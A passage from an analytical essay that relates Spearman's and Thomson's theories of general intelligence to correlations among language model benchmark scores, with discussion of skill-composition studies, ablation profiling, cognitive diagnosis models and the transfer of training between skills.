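But each period contains only seven models. If seven randomly chosen models give a correlation of 0.71, which is about the average for the second period, the true value could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.95. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and as scores approach the maximum, differences between models shrink, which can weaken correlations without any specialisation. For the period after September 2024, the first component's share fell to 64%, but this figure comes from only four models and four benchmarks.

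Krakauer used a permutation test to check how many components were larger than chance would produce. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and recorded the size of the resulting components. The first component passed the test in all seven analyses, and the second passed in none.

This is weaker evidence for a single dimension than it seems. With five benchmarks, the component sizes always add up to 5. In the analysis of all 19 models, the first component had a size of 4.50, which left 0.50 for the other four together. The second needed at least 1.48 to pass, so it could not have passed with the first that large. The same was true in six of the seven analyses. The exception used six benchmarks and nine models, and there the second component reached 1.49 but needed 1.92.

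Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by removing the first component from the scores and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer takes such negative correlations to mean that a gain in one ability, such as programming, comes with a loss in another, such as knowledge. But the calculation would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders for each model then add up to about zero, so when one is high, the others must be low on average. If the five benchmarks vary about equally, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, which is close to Krakauer's result.

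The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). The tests in each pair may draw on some of the same abilities, but the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 in the earlier period to 0.13 in the later one.

### Spearman and Thomson applied to language models

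Krakauer also applies the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to language models. If the correlations come from a mechanism that all models share, such as their basic design or the training goal of predicting the next word, they are closer to the real general ability that Spearman believed in. Shared training text, or the fact that later models are better, would make them closer to a statistical regularity, as Thomson believed.

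This mapping has two problems. First, if every model had the same design and learned from the same text, neither could explain why some models do better than others, so neither could explain why their scores correlate. A shared design might explain how one ability comes to serve many tasks, but the models would still have to differ in that ability for their scores to correlate.

Second, the improvement over time is much more like Spearman's g than Thomson's overlap, because a trend that raises every ability is a single cause of all the scores. However, the trend is a fact about the models' history, not an ability that they use. Training text could fit either account. The same passages might teach a model something that several benchmarks require, which would be overlap, or more text might improve many separate abilities.

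According to Krakauer, the best evidence against a merely statistical general factor is that the correlations stay positive among models released at about the same time. This makes the trend over time a less likely explanation, but models from the same period can still differ greatly in the scale and quality of their training. For example, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 both belong to the first period, yet Llama 2 scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 58 on a scale from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest.

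Some evidence counts against a single common cause acting alone. If scale raised all bonds equally and tests shared none, the tetrad differences would be zero, but in Ilić and Gignac's data they are not. HellaSwag and WinoGrande have something in common that is less present in the mathematics tests. Burnell and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50), so at least one feature of training is not associated with improvement in every ability.

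Overlap within clusters would explain the first of these findings, but so would a second common cause. Developers who want a model to be good at mathematics train it on all kinds of mathematics, which could improve many separate mathematical abilities at once. None of these five analyses fitted Thomson's model to the scores. Doing so would not have shown whether overlap explains the correlations, because the model would fit about as well as a general factor. To find out how much two benchmarks share, researchers have to identify the abilities, or the parts of a language model, that each one uses.

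## What are a language model's elementary abilities, and which tests share them?

Thomson could leave his bonds undefined because his mathematics did not depend on what they were. Some language model researchers have also left the elementary abilities undefined. Others have borrowed a list of abilities from human psychology or asked a language model to write one.

### Skills and texts in a random graph

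The formal model closest to Thomson's is in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), and it doesn't name the individual abilities. Arora and Goyal try to explain why many abilities improve together when developers train larger models on more text. They imagine a list of skills and a much longer list of short texts, and link each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. Each text needs k skills, which the theory treats as a random draw from the list of skills.

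One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To interpret it, a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because" and know something about demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would need the pronoun skill along with quite different ones, so a random draw of skills seems reasonable.

The theory then connects skills to prediction error. Some error in predicting the next word is unavoidable because a writer could continue in many ways. The rest, called excess error, reflects what the model has failed to understand. Arora and Goyal assume that multiple-choice questions about the texts capture this excess error almost exactly. They also rely on published scaling laws, under which excess error roughly halves when developers increase both the model's size and its training text tenfold.

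They define competence on a skill as the model's success rate on the texts that require it. If the model misreads a text, the mistake counts against all k skills that the text requires.

A low overall error does not by itself guarantee competence on most skills, since the mistakes might be concentrated on a few. Drawing each text's skills at random limits this concentration, because a text that needs one weak skill also needs k − 1 others. A large set of misread texts therefore cannot involve only a handful of skills.

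Suppose the model misreads a fraction θ of the texts. Take the weakest fraction α of the skills, and let q be the share of the lines from misread texts that lead to them. If mistakes were spread evenly, q would equal α. Slightly rearranged, the theorem says that q cannot exceed the value at which

H(θ) = kθ [q log₂(q/α) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − α))]

where H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). The left side reflects how many different sets of texts the model could misread, and the right side reflects how unlikely it is that random lines would favour the weak skills so heavily. Every other skill then has at most a fraction qθ/α of its texts misread.

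For example, if a model misreads 10% of the texts and each text needs eight skills, then for at least 80% of the skills, the model misreads at most 31% of the texts that need that skill. This limit falls to 24% with 16 skills per text and rises to 40% with four. With two, the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee is stronger when texts need more skills because each mistake is spread across more of them.

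Arora and Goyal apply the same theorem to combinations of skills. They join the texts in pairs and count a pair as misread if the model misreads either half, which at most doubles the error rate. Each joined text needs 2k random skills, or k random pairs of skills. If scaling up tenfold halves the error rate, it offsets this doubling, and the theorem then guarantees for pairs of skills what it previously guaranteed for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four.

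Their illustration assumes 10,000 skills, and a thousandfold increase in training text extends the model's competence to most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups (counting different orders separately), so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

The result doesn't depend on a list of skills or an account of how they combine, but it does assume that the skills each text requires are drawn at random. If texts that require algebra nearly always require the same seven other skills, the model's mistakes can be concentrated on those eight skills. The result also applies only to texts like those in the training data, and the model may still be bad at some skills.

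### How close is this to Thomson's model?

| | Thomson | Arora and Goyal |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary unit | A bond, left undefined | A skill, left undefined |
| What draws on the units | A test | A short text with questions |
| Number drawn | A fraction p of the pool, which differs between tests | k skills, a tiny part of the pool |
| Sampling | Random, from one pool | Random, though common skills come up more often |
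| Scoring | Contributions add up | A mistake counts against every skill the text needs |
| What varies | Test-takers, who differ in independent bonds | A single model, whose error falls as it grows |
| Result | Correlations that fit a single factor | Competence on most skills and on combinations of them |

Thomson's model and Arora and Goyal's both use a random draw from a large pool of undefined units. The important difference is that Arora and Goyal's theory has no population of test-takers, so it makes no prediction about correlations between benchmarks. If anything, a fall in one overall error rate resembles a common cause, such as the scale of training.

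Their graph can produce correlations if we add Thomson's assumptions that models differ in independent skills and that the skills' contributions add up. The following calculation is not in their paper. With 10,000 equally common skills and eight per question, two single questions share almost no skills and should correlate at 0.0008. But two benchmarks of equal length should correlate at about λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the average number of times each benchmark uses a skill. With 1,000 questions each, λ is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.44. With 10,000 each, λ is 8 and the correlation is 0.89. Benchmarks whose questions range over the same pool of skills can therefore overlap heavily even if each question uses a tiny part of it.

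A later theory, from *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), also uses a random graph but links skills directly to one another. In this theory, a model can combine several skills if chains of links connect them all. When skills have two links each on average, about 80% belong to the main connected group, and the chance that four given skills all belong to it is about 0.40. With an average of three links, the chance is 0.78. A model's ability to combine skills can therefore improve quickly even though the links accumulate gradually.

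### Testing combinations of skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora, tested the prediction about combinations with a benchmark called *Skill-Mix* (2023). They collected 101 language skills from textbooks and Wikipedia, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to show all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences about the topic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, graded most of the answers, including its own.

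GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of the combinations of two skills, 68% of those of three, 52% of four, 36% of five and 29% of six. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, earned them on 28% for two skills and 2% for three. Full marks require every skill, so some decline is inevitable as skills are added. With five skills, GPT-4 earned 86% of the points for individual skills. If it succeeded or failed at each skill independently, all five would have appeared in about 47% of cases (0.86⁵), but they appeared in 38%. Most of the decline can therefore be explained without any special difficulty in combining skills.

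Yu and colleagues also examined whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers from its training text. In a stricter version of the test that left out the 17 most common skills, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the combinations of five skills. They estimated that at most 7% of such combinations, with their topics, appeared in a large public collection of training text, so more than a third of the successes should have been new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of one another and that GPT-4's undisclosed training text was similar to the public collection.

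In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model could learn to combine skills. They fine-tuned two smaller models on 13,957 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and physical knowledge, which the models had seen only one at a time.

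After training on combinations of skills, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights earned full marks on 37% of combinations of three of these held-out skills, up from 4%, and a Mistral model with 7 billion weights rose from 8% to 49%. Training on texts with only one skill raised the Llama model's success on single held-out skills from 46% to 87%, but raised its success on combinations of three only from 4% to 5%. The models must therefore have learned something besides the individual skills from the training on combinations. Zhao and colleagues call it a "meta-skill" and note that Arora and Goyal's theory does not cover it, since the theory deals only with skills that models have seen in combination.

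Every task that needs several skills would use a general skill of combining them, so nearly all demanding tests would share it. In that respect it would be closer to Spearman's g than to one of Thomson's bonds. However, the models may have learned something narrower, such as how to fit several devices into a short paragraph. The experiment tested only that format.

Both studies used models now several generations old, and later work has looked more closely at when models fail to combine skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) stresses that a model has to recognise that a task is a combination and match each basic skill to the right step. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a small Llama model two Skill-Mix skills separately, by adding a new vocabulary item for each. The model could then use both items in one text, although it had never trained on the two skills together.

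*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports much less success with simple operations on digits and records, such as shifting a number's digits to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. The researchers stored each operation in a small block of learned numbers placed before the input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The models succeeded at most 7.6% of the time on average when they had to perform two operations in a single answer, but 88% to 100% of the time when they wrote down the first result and then performed the second operation separately.

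In the same study, researchers also trained blocks alongside particular partners. With these partners, the typical success rates in two models were 98% and 95%. When the researchers replaced the partners with newly learned blocks for the same operations, the rates fell to 13% and 0.5%, although every replacement worked at least 90% of the time alone. Two blocks can therefore perform the same operation without being interchangeable. These were small models with added blocks, and skills learned in ordinary training may combine better. The blocks usually combined well with operations that the models had learned beforehand.

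### Switching off abilities inside the model

Skill-Mix checks only whether an answer shows the skills named in the question. Nobody knows in advance which skills an ordinary benchmark's questions require. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out by switching off parts of a model and measuring which benchmark scores fell.

The study started with ten abilities based on a standard theory of human intelligence: analogies, commonsense and causal reasoning, recall from a passage, deduction, induction, stored knowledge, quantitative reasoning, relationships between people or things, spatial reasoning, and reasoning about time. For each ability, a language model wrote 2,000 questions with four possible answers. Ten volunteers, each given a sample of 50 questions, identified the intended ability 92% of the time.

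To locate an ability, Kim and colleagues computed an importance score for each weight w:

I = |∂L/∂w × w|

Here L is the model's error on the 2,000 questions, and ∂L/∂w is how quickly the error changes as the weight changes. The product estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. The researchers used this estimate to rank the weights in the MLP layers, which process each word's information separately, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They didn't change the attention layers, which carry information between words, because removing weights there as well made the model incoherent.

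They tested ten benchmarks before and after each ablation and calculated an impact score:

impact = (original score − score after ablation) / (original score − score expected from guessing)

An impact of 1 means that the model's score has fallen to the level of guessing, and 0 means that its score hasn't changed. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights solved 77.3% of the school word problems in GSM8K, where guessing scores zero. It solved 74.2% without the weights for quantitative reasoning, an impact of 0.04.

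The published impact table covers this Llama model. The six of its ten columns shown here form three pairs of benchmarks with similar labels. HumanEval and MBPP test programming, LogiQA and Logical Deduction test logic, and CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open test general knowledge.

| Ability removed | HumanEval | MBPP | LogiQA | Logical Deduction | CommonsenseQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
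| Commonsense and causes | 0.273 | 0.122 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| Recall from a passage | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| Deduction | 0.047 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Induction | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Stored knowledge | 0.266 | 0.109 | −0.010 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.086 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.227 | 0.112 | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
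| Relationships | 0.328 | 0.122 | −0.007 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| Reasoning about time | 0.243 | 0.122 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.094 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that every benchmark draws on several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can rely on different mixtures. The labels do seem to be poor guides to which abilities a benchmark tests. GSM8K scores fell most when the model lost stored knowledge (0.091) and less when it lost quantitative reasoning (0.060). LogiQA depended more on commonsense and on reasoning about time than on deduction.

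Two profiles can be compared by correlating their columns. The programming benchmarks correlate at 0.56, the logic benchmarks at −0.15 and the knowledge benchmarks at −0.42. But with only ten abilities, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, so none of these pairs is clearly alike or different.

The similarity between two tests' impact profiles also only loosely matches the correlation between their scores across models. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whose scores correlated at 0.95 in the data of Ilić and Gignac, have impact profiles that correlate at 0.24. HellaSwag and GSM8K, whose scores correlated at 0.58, have profiles that correlate at −0.16. The pair with the higher score correlation also has the higher profile correlation, but both profile correlations are within the range expected by chance.

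In the full table, 95 of the 100 impacts are positive, so almost every ablation damaged almost every benchmark. Widely shared abilities would produce this pattern, but so would general damage, since the weights that matter most for one set of multiple-choice questions may also matter for reading any question. A control could distinguish these explanations, for example by zeroing the same number of weights, selected either at random or for their importance to something unrelated. Kim and colleagues report no such control.

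Scores fell most on the programming benchmarks, which may have more to do with how they are scored than with the range of abilities they require. A program usually fails if any part of it is wrong, so making many steps slightly less reliable can lower the score a lot.

### When removal helps, and other doubts

Removing an ability improved the score in five cases, which appear as negative impacts. These were stored knowledge, quantitative reasoning and relationships on LogiQA, and relationships and reasoning about time on WinoGrande. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads a model to plausible but wrong answers on LogiQA, whose questions contain all the information needed to answer them. That would contradict Thomson's assumption that a bond never lowers a score.

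But the effects are so small that they could easily be accidental. The paper reports that accuracy rose by one or two percentage points, but its own formula implies a rise of at most 0.7 points for an impact of −0.010 on a test with four options, and less than 0.1 points for the negative impacts on WinoGrande.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. For NQ-Open without recall from a passage, the accuracies in one table give an impact of 0.33, but the impact table lists 0.088. For GSM8K, the impacts calculated from the accuracies are lower than those listed, so a single scaling error cannot explain both discrepancies. Comparing the size of impacts between benchmarks is therefore unreliable. Comparisons within one column may be safer, since the two abilities covered by both tables have the same order of importance in each.

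Kim and colleagues tested two other models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, and found that models' profiles had an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat anything above 0.5 as a sign of agreement. However, their formula gives the Llama profiles for CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open a similarity of about 0.75, even though the two are negatively correlated (−0.42). A value of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence that different models use the same abilities for a benchmark.

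The paper's summary also states that narrow fine-tuning yields only modest gains on programming benchmarks because these benchmarks require many abilities. The study did not test this claim. It fine-tuned models only to calculate the importance scores, then discarded the models. One could test the claim by training a model on one ability and measuring its programming performance before and after.

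### Listing the skills that each question needs

Educational testers also use cognitive diagnosis models to describe what tests share. As *From Scores to Skills* (2025) explains, these models give each test-taker a profile of the skills they have mastered. They also use a table called a Q-matrix, with a row for each question, a column for each skill, and a one wherever the question needs the skill. This is the same kind of table as W in Bartholomew's version of the bonds model, except that somebody chooses the ones and zeros rather than setting them at random.

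The oldest versions treat each skill as either mastered or not. In DINA, a conjunctive version, a test-taker needs every listed skill and can otherwise only guess, while in DINO any one of the skills is enough. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) notes that experts have usually built the Q-matrix by hand, which has kept the method from wider use. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out a second difficulty, that K skills allow 2ᴷ different profiles, or about 10³⁰ for 100 skills.

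*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. It used answers from 3,811 language models to 9,523 questions in five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, listed the skills each question required, which produced 13,276 different descriptions. A program then grouped descriptions with similar meanings into 100 skills. Each tested model received a mastery value between 0 and 1 for each skill, rather than an all-or-nothing score. A small neural network used these values to predict the probability of a correct answer. The network could combine skills flexibly, but higher mastery could never lower the predicted probability.

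Two questions show why flexibility is useful. The first, about people trading books, needed one skill for following events in order and another for tracking who held what:

| Skills that the tested models had | Trading question | Writing question |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% correct | 93% correct |
| First only | 33% | 97% |
| Second only | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

The trading question is close to conjunctive. If the skills' effects were additive, models with both skills should have got about 45% right (10 + 23 + 12), but they got 74%. The second question was a writing task whose two skills were obeying a word limit and adapting dialogue into Urdu. Either skill helped on its own, and the second added nothing for models that had the first. Neither scoring rule can therefore be right for all questions, though Arda and colleagues chose these two as illustrations.

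### How much do the named skills add?

A model's estimated mastery of a skill correlated at 0.73 with its accuracy on new questions assigned to that skill. But a strong model does well on nearly everything, so all 100 estimates could simply reflect its general strength. To check this, Arda and colleagues controlled for increasingly detailed records of each model's accuracy and measured the correlation that remained. For the first two controls, they repeated the calculation after shuffling the assignment of new questions to skills within each benchmark.

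| Accuracy held constant | Remaining correlation | With shuffled skills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| On each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| On each of 38 subtasks within the benchmarks | 0.021 | None reported |

The first result is weaker evidence for the named skills than it looks, because shuffled skills still gave 0.22. Knowing that a model is good at mathematics helps predict its score on any group of mathematics questions, even an arbitrary one. The second result is better evidence, since shuffling reduced the correlation to about zero. But the last step showed that once researchers know how a model does on each subtask, such as untangling a web of lies, the named skills add almost nothing to the prediction.

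This might just mean that each subtask is a narrow test of one skill. The measurements are also noisy, since some skills had as few as ten new questions. Still, an ability that several subtasks share should help predict which questions within a subtask a model gets right, and there is almost no sign of that in these results.

Even so, the Q-matrix suggests that the benchmarks overlap extensively. Seventy of the 100 skills appear in more than one benchmark, and the instruction-following benchmark IFEval covers 82% of the skills in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. However, a benchmark counts as covering a skill if even one of its questions needs it. Despite the overlap, when Arda and colleagues trained the system on the other three benchmarks and tested it on IFEval and MuSR, its predictions for individual questions were no better than chance. This was partly because 15 skills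 had no training questions, though most IFEval questions did not need any of those skills.

### Does any of these units behave like a bond?

In Thomson's model, a bond is the same thing in every test that uses it, varies independently of other bonds, and has no parts that tests can use separately. The named skills clearly do not vary independently. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules. Arda and colleagues found 1,031 strong one-sided links of this kind between pairs of skills, compared with at most 51 when they shuffled each skill's results among the models. Differences in the scale of training may explain many of these links.

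The 100 skills are also poor candidates for indivisible units. One of them, judging the truth of nested statements, covers 1,880 questions, including both logic puzzles and everyday questions about causes. About a third of the skills cover fewer than ten questions each. The system predicted answers to new questions about equally well with anything from 50 to 500 skills, so the data give no reason to prefer 100 to another number in that range.

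Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divide mathematical ability into 35 parts, physics into 27, chemistry into 58 and computer science into 12. A language model proposed the abilities, experts revised them, and the researchers chose the level of detail. For mathematics, Kim and colleagues have a single category of quantitative reasoning, alongside general ones such as deduction.

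Changing the instructions can also change the list. Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 2,470 questions twice from the question alone, and the wording of the two sets of labels overlapped by 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale. When the model also saw a worked solution, the overlap with the question-only labels was 0.37. Human judges accepted 84% of a sample of the original assignments, so the labels are mostly reasonable, but different reasonable descriptions of the same question can imply different skill overlaps.

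The correlation that Thomson's formula gives depends on how finely a researcher divides skills, even when the tests and scores stay the same. Suppose tests A and B each use six narrow skills and have three in common. The formula gives a correlation of 0.50. If a researcher merges the narrow skills into three broad ones that both tests use, the overlap becomes complete and the formula gives 1. If another researcher finds that each shared skill consists of two parts, and that each test uses a different part, the overlap disappears and the formula gives 0.

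Letting a computer find unnamed units does not solve the problem. Arda and colleagues compared their system, which uses named skills, with one that gives each model between 232 and 1,024 unnamed abilities. The system with unnamed abilities predicted answers to new questions slightly better, but those abilities differed each time the researchers trained it. The estimates for the named skills correlated at 0.96 between runs, largely because the same Q-matrix fixed the skills' meaning in advance.

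Individual weights are ready-made units, but in a standard language model every weight takes part in every answer, so every benchmark uses the whole pool. Benchmarks differ only in how much each weight matters to them. This is closer to McFarland's version of the theory, which has continuous weights, than to Thomson's. Kim and colleagues set the top 1.024% of weights to zero, which turned a gradual scale into a list of included weights, and the cut-off again affects the overlap. For their summary diagram, they count a benchmark as depending on an ability only if the impact exceeds 0.05. By that rule, GSM8K and NQ-Open each depend on eight abilities and share seven, while four of the ten benchmarks depend on none.

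Thomson's last condition at least suggests a way to check whether a proposed skill is a single bond. The skill is too broad if training can improve one part of it without changing another and some test uses only one of those parts. Listing skills by reading the test questions cannot show this, because two abilities that look like one may still be able to change separately.

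## What does overlap imply for training or removing one skill?

In 1901, fifteen years before Thomson published his dice experiment, many educators believed that studying Latin or geometry strengthened the whole mind. The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) looked for skills that seem to be a single ability but change separately. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, they trained people on one task and tested them on similar ones before and after the training. For instance, some people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and were tested on marking other kinds of words.

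Others practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Their estimates of other shapes improved less, and for some people not at all. One person was an exception, apparently after forming a habit of allowing for a constant error, which helps with any shape.

The effect of practice was uneven even between neighbouring sizes. For areas of 41 square centimetres, one person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres, but for areas of 42 it was only 3.1. With only ten guesses at each size, chance could explain a single difference like this, but four of the six series had more large jumps in error between neighbouring sizes than chance could plausibly explain. The researchers concluded that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned" in both tasks.

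Thorndike's view of the mind was close to Thomson's. *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike* (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008) quotes Spearman's complaint that Thorndike took the mind to consist of countless minute elements connected by "bonds". Thorndike and Thomson were also close friends, and Thomson spent the academic year 1923–24 in New York at Thorndike's invitation.

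Thomson wrote about transfer several times. *A Sampling Theory of Ability* discusses it immediately after setting out the theory, and Thomson gave it a chapter in a 1924 textbook. *Intelligence, Education, and Society* (Deary, Brett and colleagues, 2025) lists among his papers a 1944 lecture on how university students' skills carry over into their working lives.

The sampling theory is easy to combine with the theory of identical elements, because people can learn many of the things that Thomson counted as bonds. Training that strengthens some bonds should improve performance on every other test that uses them. Spearman, by contrast, told a conference in 1931 that training could no more raise a person's g than make the person taller.

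### What counts as an element?

Thorndike never said precisely what an element was. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of research on training, points out that researchers are arguing in a circle if they observe transfer and then infer that the tasks shared elements. Estimating richness from correlations has the same weakness.

Mark Singley and John Anderson avoided circular reasoning in the 1980s by writing down the elements of each task. Each element was a production rule, an instruction to take a certain action whenever certain conditions hold. They taught people three text editors in different orders and wrote 107 rules that could simulate editing in all three. Some rules applied to every editor, some to two and some to only one. The predicted transfer was the percentage of rules two editors shared, with more weight on rules used often. This is much the same quantity as the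 overlap in Thomson's model.

The common rules predicted too little transfer in one important case, between the two editors that worked line by line and the third, which displayed a whole screen of text. Taatgen, in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), reports 62% transfer, compared with a prediction of 33%.

Taatgen's explanation is that production rules are too large. A rule for adding columns of figures refers to carrying a one, so it matches no rule for subtraction, even though the two procedures move information in similar ways. His theory separates such specific content from general operations that compare two pieces of information or copy one from place to place. The version in *Diminishing Return in Transfer* has 1,188 possible comparisons, 504 possible copying operations and one operation that fetches specific content from memory. With these smaller elements, his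 model predicted the transfer between editors better than production rules had. Dividing skills more finely can therefore reveal overlap as well as make it disappear.

Even within one skill, some parts transfer and others do not. *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) reports that learning to write code in LISP, Prolog or Pascal gave students little or no advantage when they began writing code in another of the three. But students who had learned Prolog were faster at reading the parts of the LISP instructions about concepts that both languages use. The overlap between two programming languages therefore depends on whether one measures coding or understanding.

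### Training one test out of four

The calculations below apply Thomson's assumptions to the four tests with richnesses of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, which use 640, 490, 360 and 250 of the 1,000 bonds in the pool. They do not come from any of these works.

Suppose that training strengthens every bond of test 1 by the same amount. Each test drew its bonds without regard to the others, so on average 64% of the bonds in tests 2, 3 and 4 are also strengthened. For test 4, that is 160 of its 250 bonds. Training on test 4 instead would strengthen the same 160 shared bonds, but these are only 25% of test 1's bonds. In general, training on a test of richness p strengthens, on average, a fraction p of the bonds of every other test, so practice on a broad skill transfers more to other skills than practice on a narrow one.

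This difference disappears if the gains are measured in standard deviations. If each bond rises by d standard deviations, test 1 gains 640d / √640 and test 4 gains 160d / √250. The ratio of the second gain to the first is

160 / √(640 × 250) = 0.40

This is the correlation between the two tests, the same ratio that applied to losses from an injury. The direction no longer matters because test 4 has fewer bonds, so each must improve more to raise the test's score by one standard deviation.

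To improve test 4 alone, developers would have to train only its specific bonds. A bond of test 4 is specific if tests 1, 2 and 3 all miss it, which has a probability of 0.36 × 0.51 × 0.64, or about 0.12. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

| Test | Bonds used | Specific bonds | Specific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 157 | 24% |
| 2 | 490 | 85 | 17% |
| 3 | 360 | 50 | 14% |
| 4 | 250 | 29 | 12% |

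With additive scoring, training only the 29 bonds specific to test 4 gives 12% of the gain from training all 250 by the same amount. To produce the full gain, each of the 29 would have to improve about 8.5 times as much.

The specific share shrinks with each additional skill that developers want to leave unchanged. With ten other tests of richness 0.3, the share is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, which is 7 of test 4's 250 bonds. With sixteen such tests, fewer than one specific bond remains on average. A larger pool would contain more specific bonds, but they would make up the same share of the test. If all of a language model's skills drew evenly on one pool, almost none of them would have enough bonds of its own to train separately.

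Because scoring is additive, training can still raise one test's score alone, though less directly, by offsetting the gains on the other tests. Training all the bonds of test 4 by d adds 160d to the score on test 1, and weakening test 1's 157 specific bonds by about d each cancels that gain. For test 3, the specific bonds would have to fall by about 1.8d each. If the gains on all three other tests were offset this way, only test 4's score would rise, even though training had changed many of the bonds that the four tests share. Unchanged scores are therefore weak evidence that training did not affect the other skills.

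### Removing one skill

Suppose that a model has all 1,000 bonds, that each contributes equally, and that developers want to remove the skill measured by test 4. Removing all 250 bonds that test 4 uses would reduce its score to zero, but would also remove 25% of the bonds used by each of the other tests. Removing only the 29 bonds specific to test 4 would leave the other scores unchanged but, with additive scoring, would lower the test 4 score by only 12%.

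The result is very different if scoring is conjunctive. Suppose that each task in test 4 needs ten of the test's bonds, drawn at random. A task survives only if none of its ten bonds is among those removed, so the surviving share is

(1 − 0.1175)¹⁰ = 0.29

Removing 12% of the bonds has disabled 71% of the tasks, and the other tests have still lost nothing. The effect depends on how many bonds a task needs and how many other skills the developers want to spare:

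| Bonds needed per task | Tasks surviving, three other tests spared (29 bonds removed) | Tasks surviving, ten other tests spared (7 bonds removed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 54% | 87% |
| 10 | 29% | 75% |
| 20 | 8% | 56% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 32% |

The last column again assumes that the ten other tests each have a richness of 0.3. Selective removal works best on complicated tasks and becomes less effective when there are more skills to preserve.

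Removing too many bonds also does more damage under conjunctive scoring. If developers removed all 250 bonds of test 4, and tasks in the other tests also needed ten bonds each, only about 6% of those tasks would remain solvable (0.75¹⁰).

Removing a skill has less effect when tasks can be solved in more than one way. If each task in test 4 could be solved with either of two separate sets of ten bonds, removing the 29 specific bonds would leave 49% of the tasks solvable instead of 29%. Arda and colleagues found a writing question on which either of two skills helped, so such tasks may not be rare.

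### Why adding and removing differ

Conjunctive scoring makes it easier to remove one skill selectively than to train one. Suppose a model has 90% of the bonds in the pool, scattered at random, and each task needs ten particular bonds. The model solves about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the tasks in each test. The table shows the effect of adding or removing bonds that belong to test 4.

| Change to the model | Tasks solved in test 4 | Tasks solved in each other test |
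|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Add the missing specific bonds of test 4 | 40% | 35% |
| Add all the missing bonds of test 4 | 100% | 46% |
| Remove the specific bonds of test 4 | 10% | 35% |
| Remove all the bonds of test 4 | 0% | 2% |

Changing only the 29 bonds specific to test 4 can raise its score by 5 percentage points or lower it by 25. A task fails if any one of its ten bonds is missing, so supplying a bond makes the task succeed only if the other nine are already there. To improve test 4 much further, developers have to supply shared bonds, which also improves the other tests. With additive scoring, the asymmetry between gains and losses disappears because strengthening a bond raises the score as much as weakening it by the same amount lowers it.

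Training can still be selective in a weak model. If the model starts with only half of the bonds, it solves about 0.1% of the tasks in each test. Training that supplies all of test 4's missing bonds raises its score to 100% but raises the other tests only to 0.9%, because most of their tasks still lack several bonds. In a model that starts with 90% of the bonds, many tasks are missing only one, so the same training lets the model solve far more of them.

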